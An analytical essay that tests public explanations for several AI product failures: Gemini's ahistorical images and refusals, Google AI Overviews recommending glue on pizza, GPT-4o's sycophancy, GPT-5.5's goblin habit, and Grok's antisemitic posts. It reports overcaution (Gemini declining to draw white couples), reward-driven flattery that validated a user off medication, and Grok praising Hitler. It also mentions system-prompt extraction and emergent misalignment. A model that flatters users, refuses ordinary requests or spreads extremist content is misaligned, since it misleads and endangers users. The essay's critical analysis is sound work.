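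Solana writes for a newsletter that was openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, and nobody outside the company can check the sources. But the technical description is specific, and the method was ordinary. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes a later system in which GPT-4 wrote the prompts that went to the image model. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* now documents a similar tool, which is on by default for several later versions of Imagen.

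The prompt-rewriting explanation is partly confirmed. It accounts for the false pictures, and both the insiders' description and the first fault Raghavan described support it, but it doesn't account for the refusals. Platformer attributed those to rewriting too, but adding words to a request for a white couple wouldn't normally make a chatbot decline it, and Raghavan treated excessive caution as a separate fault. Stratechery's suggestion that too much RLHF made Gemini overcautious remains unresolved, because a strict filter could have had the same effect.

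Raghavan's account also partly confirms the theory of overcorrection. He wrote that the faults had "led the model to overcompensate in some cases", but he gave Google's worldwide audience as the reason for showing a range of people and didn't mention biased training images.

### Testing and warnings

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on 27 February that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". In the memo, which Albergotti published in full, Pichai promised better launch processes and more testing but did not say what had caused the problem.

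A few days later Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, was more direct, telling an audience in San Francisco that the company had "definitely messed up", "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). SiliconANGLE (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that Google had put the feature through several internal reviews but had not tested all the ways it might produce unexpected results.

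This broadly confirms what Willner and Silver had suspected about Google's preparation. But Solana's sources claimed that colleagues had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch. If so, Google's testing had found the fault and somebody decided to release the feature anyway, which more testing would not have prevented. In Time, Mitchell offered a third explanation, guessing that Google had given too little power to people who are good at predicting how the public will use a product. In all three explanations, the failure came from company decisions, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right.

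### Did anyone test the claim about culture?

The claim that Google's politics caused the failure became more detailed over the following month. Stratechery moved from blaming timidity to blaming culture, and called for Pichai's removal. In March, *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) reported interviews with several former employees who blamed the company's devotion to diversity programs. One, a former AI researcher, said, "The model is just a reflection of the people who trained it."

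The most prominent, Shaun Maguire, left Google's investment arm in 2019, more than four years before Gemini's launch. His evidence was about hiring and promotion, and the investment arm called it baseless. Even if his account were true, it wouldn't show how the image feature came to produce historically inaccurate pictures.

Testing the claim requires a prediction that other explanations don't share, such as that companies with different cultures would avoid the fault. On 1 March, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported that Meta's image generator was also producing Black popes and a diverse group of founding fathers. Together with the DALL-E 2 case, this is evidence against any explanation that depends on something unique to Google. A broader version of the claim, in which much of Silicon Valley shares the same politics, could still be true, but the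 evidence fits equally well with several companies having copied the same crude technique.

The best attempt at a test was Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024), which looked at pairs of opposite requests. Users had found that Gemini would argue against having children but not for it, and would defend the idea that rights come from a social contract but not the idea that they come from God. If a chatbot grants one request and refuses the opposite one, its output has a bias that anyone can measure. But most of these pairs came from viral posts, and Google was changing Gemini's answers as people tested them. Mowshowitz noted that refusals also varied from one attempt to the next. A fair test would have needed a list of pairs chosen in advance, with many attempts at each.

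Such a test could show that Gemini leaned left, as Brin conceded it did "in many cases", but not why. Brin said that Google didn't fully understand the cause and hadn't intended it, and that other companies' models gave similar answers if people tested them deeply enough. A lean could come from the training text, the human raters, the hidden instructions or a wish to avoid bad press. Only internal records could link it to the beliefs of staff, for example messages showing that managers dismissed the warnings for political reasons, and nobody has published such records.

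The culture explanation is therefore unresolved. Culture probably mattered in a loose sense, since somebody at Google decided that pictures should show a range of people, but there is no good evidence for the stronger claim that staff set out to falsify history. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, called the diversity feature "well-intended" but applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'* (2024). He could be expected to say that, but his account also fits the pictures, because a company that wanted to flatter minorities would be unlikely to show them as Nazis on purpose.

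### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, short written answers above the search results. Within about a week, people had found one that recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza and another that recommended eating rocks. The Verge's *Google promised a better search experience* reported the pizza answer on 23 May, and its web address includes the word "hallucinations".

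A language model *hallucinates* when it makes up something that neither its sources nor the facts support. AI Overviews search the web and then write an answer from what they find, so a bad answer may repeat a bad page or include something that isn't on a good one. A reader can often tell which happened by opening the links.

By that test, the famous answers were mostly not hallucinations. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reported that people had traced some of them to decade-old comments written as a spoof. Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* had blamed "obvious satire and shitposting" before Google explained anything.

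Google published its account, *AI Overviews*, on 30 May. Hardly anyone had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious pages addressed the question, a gap Google calls a "data void". The search found a satirical article on the subject because a geological software company had republished it on its website. Gizmodo's *Google explains why it suggested adding glue to pizza* named The Onion as a source of the satire. The suggestion to add glue to pizza came from a discussion forum. Google added that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'".

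The evidence shows that the answers about glue and rocks were not hallucinations, if the word means making things up. But Google's account slightly understates the model's share of the fault. The model missed the meaning of the jokes it repeated as advice. Google listed satire among the things its system interpreted badly, and admitted that the model had misread ordinary pages in a small number of cases. The fault was therefore partly in the retrieved text and partly in how the model interpreted it.

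Google also reported a reassuring figure: it had found a "content policy violation" on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That category covers harmful or obscene material, so the figure doesn't count answers that are only wrong, like the one about glue. Google said the feature was about as accurate as its older "featured snippets" but didn't publish an accuracy rate for either.

### The screenshots that were fake

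Google said some of the most alarming answers in circulation were fake, including screenshots about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. The glue and rock answers were genuine.

Before that, the company had said that some screenshots were fake but not which ones. Pixel Envy quoted a writer who took the depression answer as real and cited it as proof that companies knowingly release tools that aren't ready. Google apparently never gave that answer, so the writer was explaining something that hadn't happened, although the glue answer could support the same complaint.

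Google advised anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. This was a poor test because Google had already started removing bad answers by hand, so a harmless result could mean that the screenshot was fake or that Google had fixed the answer. Google's own logs would be the best evidence, so the claim that those three kinds of answer never appeared rests on the company's word.

### Repairs for different layers

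The two failures looked alike from outside, since in both of them a Google product stated or showed something absurd. But a repair has to match the layer where the fault lies:

| Fault | Likely layer | A repair that could work | A repair that would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False historical pictures | Hidden rewriting of the request | Leave historical requests alone | More varied training pictures |
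| Refusal to draw white couples | Training or a filter | Retrain the model or loosen the filter | Different added words |
| Glue and rocks | Retrieved text, and how the model read it | Exclude jokes, or show no AI answer | Removing the jokes from the training data |

Hidden rewriting of requests is best grouped with the system prompt, because the company adds words that the user doesn't see, though here the words change with every request. Mitchell had argued to The Washington Post that companies should fix the training data instead of patching the system afterwards. Better data might have made the rewriting unnecessary. But as long as the rewriting stayed in place, even an image model trained on perfectly balanced pictures would still have received requests for Asian founding fathers and drawn them. Ars Technica suggested the more direct fix of changing the instructions so that the system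 stopped adding diversity to historical subjects.

Google reported making more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews. It limited the use of satire and forum posts as sources, and it stopped showing AI answers to some kinds of question. Fortune (2024) reported that the research firm BrightEdge had found a fall in the share of searches with an AI answer, from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures and said the sample was unrepresentative. Showing fewer answers reduces the number of bad ones but does not make the system better at recognising jokes.

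In June, a developer named Colin McMillen searched Google for how much glue to add to pizza and again got a recommendation, 9to5Google reported. The answer cited news articles about the original mistake. These citations support the view that the fault lay in retrieval, and suggest the same kind of feedback loop that may have affected Bing. They also weaken the "data void" explanation, because by then reputable publications had written plenty about glue on pizza and reported the advice as a blunder, yet the system still presented it as advice. A filter for satire and forum posts would not have caught these articles.

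## ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 and its goblins in 2026

Google never disclosed what it had "tuned" in Gemini. OpenAI disclosed more about two later faults in ChatGPT. In April 2025 an update made the chatbot praise almost anything people wrote to it, and a year later the company explained why its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI blamed reward signals both times, but it published much better evidence for its explanation of the goblins.

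### From release to rollback

In spring 2025 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had updated several times since its launch in May 2024. Users were already complaining about its flattery before the update that made the problem famous. In *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem*, published on 22 April, Crouse (2025) blamed the flattery on an update of 27 March.

OpenAI began releasing the next version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". The same day, someone told him on X that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". He agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025).

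Over the weekend, people posted examples. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reported that when one person claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", ChatGPT replied, "That's incredibly powerful." It called someone's plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius", according to Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us*. It also praised a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth.

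On Sunday evening Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", BGR reported. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation on Tuesday 29 April and a longer one on Friday 2 May.

### The prompt, the business model and the ratings

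The most concrete early theory, that the system prompt caused the flattery, came from Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI. He wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the prompt before and after the change, and *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) put the two versions side by side on 29 April. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "sycophantic flattery".

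This was weaker evidence than it looked, because an instruction to stop flattering people can reduce flattery whatever caused it. Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase was not the cause, and that other people had noticed it had been in the prompt for much longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports a different explanation from Mikhail Parakhin, who had run Bing at Microsoft during the Sydney affair. He argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the habit is in its weights and a new prompt can't easily remove it. His explanation was closer to the truth, and OpenAI's decision to withdraw the whole model supports it.

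The Decoder had noted on 26 April that the latest ChatGPT model was available through the API, so outsiders could have tested the prompt theory there.

The evidence contradicts the claim that the phrase caused the flattery, though an old instruction can affect a retrained model more strongly, so the phrase might have made the flattery slightly worse. The theory persisted after OpenAI had ruled the phrase out. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed McLaughlin's remark among the signs of a premature release without mentioning OpenAI's correction.

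Other people blamed OpenAI's business interests. Nolan thought the flattery probably came from optimising the chatbot for engagement. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, compared it to subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel, though he argued that such a pattern could arise by accident. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* went further and called the flattery "strategic", a way to keep people talking.

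*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the best later evidence on this. The two New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025 the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. The team tested several candidate versions on some of its users, and OpenAI released one that staff called HH. According to four employees, users had preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

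Engagement therefore influenced which version the public got, which partly confirms the theory but doesn't show that anyone set out to make the model flatter users. Lambert (2025) had talked to people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories, and wrote in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that user retention wasn't "remotely on their radar". Both accounts could be accurate, because the people who train the candidate models may not be the people who choose between them. OpenAI had also written a rule against sycophancy into its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The claim that the flattery was deliberate remains unresolved, with little evidence for it.

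The journalist Kelsey Piper made the best early guess, which Nolan quoted on 29 April. Piper suggested that OpenAI had been A/B testing new personalities, giving some users a new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. She reasoned that a flattering answer would probably win a side-by-side comparison, but that people would hate flattery once it was everywhere. OpenAI later confirmed that the update had done well in A/B tests. It is less certain that people in general hated the flattery, because the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users and, as Goedecke pointed out, only the company knew how everyone else felt.

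Goedecke also blamed training that rewards a model when people click thumbs-up on an answer. He passed on a more unusual theory from Parakhin about memory, the feature that lets a chatbot keep notes on its users. Parakhin recalled that people had reacted badly to seeing descriptions of themselves such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and said this was the reason for the "extreme sycophancy RLHF". Parakhin was by then a former Microsoft executive, so it isn't clear that his story describes OpenAI's training. The memory theory is unresolved. OpenAI later wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

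### OpenAI revises its account

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its post of 29 April, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The post gave no details of the training or the tests. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the post "relatively thin", and Zvi Mowshowitz called it "paper thin" in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*.

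OpenAI's 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is several times longer. It includes a timeline, describes how the company trains and tests its models, and gives a different diagnosis, in which user feedback was only one of several changes that had combined badly.

The two posts also seem inconsistent about the thumbs buttons. In April OpenAI listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the ordinary ways it taught its models. In May it wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on that feedback. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that this appeared to be the first time, since the company had collected the ratings for years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, read the post the same way. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, but both statements could be true if it had previously used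 the ratings in another way, such as choosing good answers for the model to imitate, and had only now turned them into a reward.

Counting McLaughlin's remark, people at OpenAI had given three accounts in less than a week. Revising an explanation that quickly is a good sign if the investigation is ongoing, but readers may remember only one version. On 6 May, Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) attributed the flattery only to the thumbs buttons, although OpenAI had by then described them as one of several factors.

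### How a new reward can change the winning answer

OpenAI first trains its models to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer the model writes, for example on whether it is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it.

The simplest way to combine several signals is a weighted sum. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the total reward is

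$$R(x, y) = \sum_k w_k \, r_k(x, y)$$

where $r_k$ is the score from signal $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that engineers give it. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but it does say that the relative weights of the signals shape the model's behaviour. If the weights have to add up to 1, a new signal takes influence away from the existing ones.

For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback probably amplified the problem, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

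An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering answer. The main signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Engineers then consider two changes:

- They add a thumbs signal with 30% of the weight, leaving 70% for the main signal. It gives the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.
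- They let the model use its memory of the user, which makes the flattery more personal. The main signal mistakes this for helpfulness and raises the flattering answer's score from 0.5 to 0.6.

| Training setup (invented numbers) | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.80 | 0.50 | Frank |
| Memory change only | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.68 | 0.62 | Frank |
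| Both changes | 0.68 | 0.69 | Flattering |

The frank answer wins with either change alone but loses when both are made. An engineer who tested each change separately and checked only which answer won would have approved both. The final margin is tiny, but training repeats such comparisons over a huge number of answers, so it can change how the model usually responds.

Lambert inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that GPT-4o had learned to exploit that model's weaknesses. He also quoted John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. The thumbs buttons collect ratings from that person, who has more reason to enjoy compliments than a stranger would.

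OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The company could have tested it by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measuring how much each version flattered users. If OpenAI did this, it hasn't published the results. Georgetown Law noted in July that the company had released only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

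The interviews give some support to the explanation based on user ratings. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that met on the Monday after the release concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The explanation is therefore partly confirmed. User ratings were one cause among several, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery they account for.

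### Staff who thought the model felt off

The May post is more convincing about how the fault reached the public. Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests, hands-on trials by its own experts, and A/B tests. The automated tests "generally looked good", and people in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. But none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec forbade it.

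The A/B tests could not make up for this. If people approve of flattery, a flattering model will score better on a test that counts approval.

Some experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the measurements over their impressions, which it later admitted was "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was glad that it had now plainly admitted running no tests for sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

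The New York Times interviews suggest the warning was more specific than OpenAI had implied. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate people in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

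Both accounts could be true, because the team could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it in the formal review. But anyone who read only OpenAI's post would think the testers had felt only vaguely uneasy, when several had apparently identified the problem.

Georgetown Law connects the release to a wider decline in safety work at OpenAI, including departures from its safety teams and less time for testing. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but there is no direct evidence that more safety staff would have stopped the update, and OpenAI overruled the employees who did notice the fault.

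### Flattery in the version OpenAI restored

When OpenAI withdrew HH, users went back to the version from late March, known inside the company as GG. OpenAI described its behaviour as "more balanced". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of the versions Altman had called "sycophant-y". OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Two weeks after the rollback, Futurism saw little evidence that anything had changed.

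If the thumbs reward described in the May post was new in late April, it can't have caused the flattery that people were complaining about in March, though it may explain why the problem suddenly got worse. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* described a steady trend towards sycophancy in GPT-4o that the update amplified.

Experiments on other models suggest a more general cause. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that in 2023 researchers at Anthropic found "consistent patterns" of sycophancy in assistants trained on human feedback. The assistants repeated users' mistakes and adjusted their answers to match users' beliefs. Georgetown Law describes one of the researchers' tests, which used 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that only volcanoes form mountains. Models trained to predict human preferences sometimes scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception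 above a correct one.

These results support the experts who had told reporters that the problem had causes beyond one update. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Adler warned that a company trying to train flattery away might only teach the model to flatter more subtly. The results confirm Koyejo's claim as an explanation of why such models are prone to flattery, but it can't explain why ChatGPT got so much worse on one particular Friday.

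The distinction also matters in court. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, had sued after he killed himself in April. He began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the HH update came out, so that update can't have started the problem in his case. After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a different fault from the one described in its May post. Lawyers in such cases can demand internal messages and test results.

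### "Never talk about goblins"

In late April 2026, the public learned of another odd habit from an instruction meant to suppress it. OpenAI had posted the system prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, as part of the tool's open-source code. The prompt twice instructed the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

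Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* raised the possibility that the words were a hidden alarm for detecting attacks on the prompt, but said such words would probably be more random. Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Nick Pash, who worked on Codex, replied that "it really isn't a marketing gimmick".

Regular users already knew about the goblins. In March, participants in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, had suggested that the model learned the habit from engineers, who joke about gremlins in their machines, and that later tuning might have reinforced it. One participant, who had worked as an engineer for 20 years, could not remember hearing such jokes at work. Another suggested that OpenAI had made the model overuse a word as a watermark, so that its writing would be easier to recognise.

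More guesses followed in April, and *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected several. The blogger Scott Alexander thought AIs that try too hard to write well become fixated on a few tricks. He guessed a couple of human raters had liked goblin imagery and a quirk of training had exaggerated their approval. Amanda Askell of Anthropic said she hoped the raters "just love goblins". Andy Ayrey, who is known for his experiments with chatbots, suspected heavy training on coding problems was the cause, because good engineers often call mysterious bugs "cursed".

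The post's author also ran a quick experiment, giving five GPT models several short prompts ten times each, with and without the Codex instructions. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" every time. When asked what it would discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The author took the results as evidence against the theory that human feedback had caused the habit, and leaned towards coding personas as the cause.

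The experiment used the wrong kind of question. People had complained that the model slipped goblins into metaphors while explaining something else, so a question with a one-word answer was unlikely to reveal the habit. Half of the trials also used instructions that forbade goblins. Finally, ten attempts were too few to detect an uncommon word. If one answer in 100 contained a goblin, ten attempts would produce none about 90% of the time.

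### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) appeared on 29 April, a day or so after the instruction became a joke online, but the company had been looking into the habit for months. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar with them, staff counted its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company wasn't alarmed at the time. OpenAI doesn't state how common the words were before the launch.

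The words became more common still with GPT-5.4 in March, and this time staff found a useful clue. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Those two figures imply that goblins were far more frequent in a Nerdy response than in any other:

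$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

A playful prompt alone could have caused some of this. To find out whether training also contributed, the staff compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

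OpenAI didn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21. If the reward had been equally likely to favour answers with or without creatures in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would have favoured those with creatures in at least 16 out of 21 only about 1% of the time. The preference was therefore probably real, but the reward may not have favoured the words themselves. Answers with goblins in them may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. The staff could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring it again, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

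The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't immediately explain why goblins also appeared for people without it. The staff tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without that prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions tripled with the prompt, for example, they also roughly tripled without it, from a much lower starting point.

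This can happen because all of ChatGPT's personalities use the same weights, so a habit that training rewards under one prompt can appear under another. OpenAI then made the spread worse by reusing the model's own answers as examples for it to imitate. Some of those examples contained goblins, so the next round of training taught the model to mention them even without a reward. Staff found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5, including raccoons and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

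OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins fell. This is weak evidence that the reward was to blame, since removing a personality that produced two-thirds of the mentions would have cut the total whatever the cause. The later increase with GPT-5.5 is more informative, because ChatGPT never offered that model with the Nerdy personality. An increase is what one would expect if the habit had spread through the training. GPT-5.5 had started training before the staff found the cause, so OpenAI added the instruction to Codex as a stopgap. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words.

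Alexander's guess was the best of those from April. He was right that post-training had rewarded a stylistic trick too heavily, but his guess is only partly confirmed, because OpenAI traced the preference to a reward for one personality and didn't say whether human raters had produced it. The Hacker News suggestion of reinforcement during tuning was also broadly right. Ayrey was right to blame training but chose the wrong part of it. The audit contradicts the watermark theory and the quick experiment's conclusion. It also makes a publicity stunt implausible, as does independent evidence from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, which posted a chart of creature words in successive GPT models and confirmed that the habit was real.

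### Which postmortem shows its evidence

OpenAI's goblin post gives readers much more to check. The company counted the words, found where they were concentrated, compared rewarded answers for the same tasks, and tested whether the habit appeared without the Nerdy prompt. Any of these steps could have produced evidence against its theory. The audit is strong by the standards of company postmortems, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI didn't report retraining a model without the suspect reward.

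The flattery post has no such measurements. It doesn't say how much more sycophantic HH was than GG, how much weight the thumbs signal had, or how the main signal scored flattering answers. John Pressman, who writes about language models, argued that there was "simply not enough detail" to tell a minor mistake from a serious failure. Mowshowitz agreed that the origin of the flattery was still unclear but thought the post revealed enough about the decision to release the model, which he considered alarming. The flattery post is more candid about that decision than the goblin post is about similar ones, since OpenAI admitted that it had set aside its own experts' doubts. The goblin post says little about who decided to release models with a habit that staff had already noticed.

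Part of the difference may be that mentions of goblins are easier to count than flattery, which is a matter of judgement. OpenAI also had little to lose by being open about goblins, whereas flattery had been linked to people's delusions. But the company presumably had the records in 2025 to make a similar comparison, showing how the thumbs signal and the main signal had each scored frank and flattering answers to the same prompts.

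## Grok's extremist posts, 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published almost no measurements when it explained three failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025, and its own statements are still the main evidence for what caused them. OpenAI, by contrast, supported its account of the goblins with counts that readers could examine. xAI owns the social network X, where anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. People can also use Grok privately.

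### Blaming an employee, twice

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. Grok mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that someone had changed the prompt. He blamed a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had thought the change would help. He added that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out.

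On 14 May Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about organised killings of white people, in reply to unrelated questions. One user asked about a baseball player's salary and got a reply that never mentioned baseball. Before xAI commented, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial said in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide?* that it is "not actually easy" to make a model spread one person's ideology quickly. That makes retraining a less likely cause than a change an employee can make in minutes, such as editing the system prompt.

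xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and then blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. Someone had got around the company's review process, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to stop employees from changing them without review.

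xAI has confirmed that the problem was in the system prompt in both cases. The "rogue employee" explanation is unresolved. In May xAI gave no name and no technical details, and VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* left open whether the change was a political stunt, a protest by an unhappy employee or a failed experiment. Many people suspected Musk because the change was made early in the morning, but the timing is weak evidence against any particular person. xAI could have published its record of the change with the name removed, showing the added text and how it bypassed review. Even then, the employee's action would explain only what triggered the incident, not why one person could still rewrite the chatbot's instructions three months after the first incident.

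Grok also wrote in mid-May that it was "skeptical" that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. DeepLearning.AI's *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reported that xAI attributed this to the same modification, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that the company had not clarified whether the two were connected. An instruction about South Africa wouldn't obviously have this effect, so the cause of the Holocaust reply is unresolved too.

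### Praise for Hitler

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, the company added two instructions to the published prompt. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The other told it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

On 8 July someone asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot. CBS News reported that Grok named her as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and wrote of her surname, "Every damn time, as they say". The phrase is an antisemitic meme. Someone had set up the fake Steinberg account to make people angry. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." It also called itself "MechaHitler",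 after a video-game villain.

The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of Congress from both parties sent to Musk, says Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour. xAI disabled @grok that afternoon.

### Theories from that week

Several experts blamed Grok's training data. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the posts did not surprise him because language models first train on unfiltered online text (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, pointed out that Grok's training text included posts from X.

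In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, a reporter asked Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, whether X's increasingly right-wing users had spoiled the data. Messing thought it possible but "hard to say for sure" without seeing the data. The reporter added that a gradual drift would not explain such a sudden change.

Other people blamed the new line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI deleted on the day of the posts. Mahadevan said that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Messing disagreed, saying that if that one line was all that had kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, it was "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He thought a change in training was a more likely cause.

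In *No, Grok, No*, Zvi Mowshowitz was also confident that the same line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT or its main rivals. He quoted an observer, Wyatt Walls, who had noticed a larger change to the prompt two days earlier, which removed instructions to be cautious about posts on X and search results.

Mowshowitz's default explanation was fine-tuning. He raised the possibility of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Training Grok to be less "woke" might have shifted its whole character in a similar way. xAI did have political aims for Grok's training. In June Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on, and Business Insider found, according to CBS News, that xAI had told its human trainers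 to look for "woke ideology". But neither fact shows that training caused the posts of 8 July.

On 9 July, Musk at least partly blamed the users, writing, "Grok was too compliant to user prompts. Too eager to please and be manipulated ..." Messing thought this explanation had some merit but didn't fully explain the pro-Nazi posts.

A less prominent theory was that xAI was retrieving recent posts and feeding them into the text Grok worked from. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay concluded this after noticing that Grok had tagged someone in an unrelated thread and referred to a different post.

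### Grok's explanations of itself

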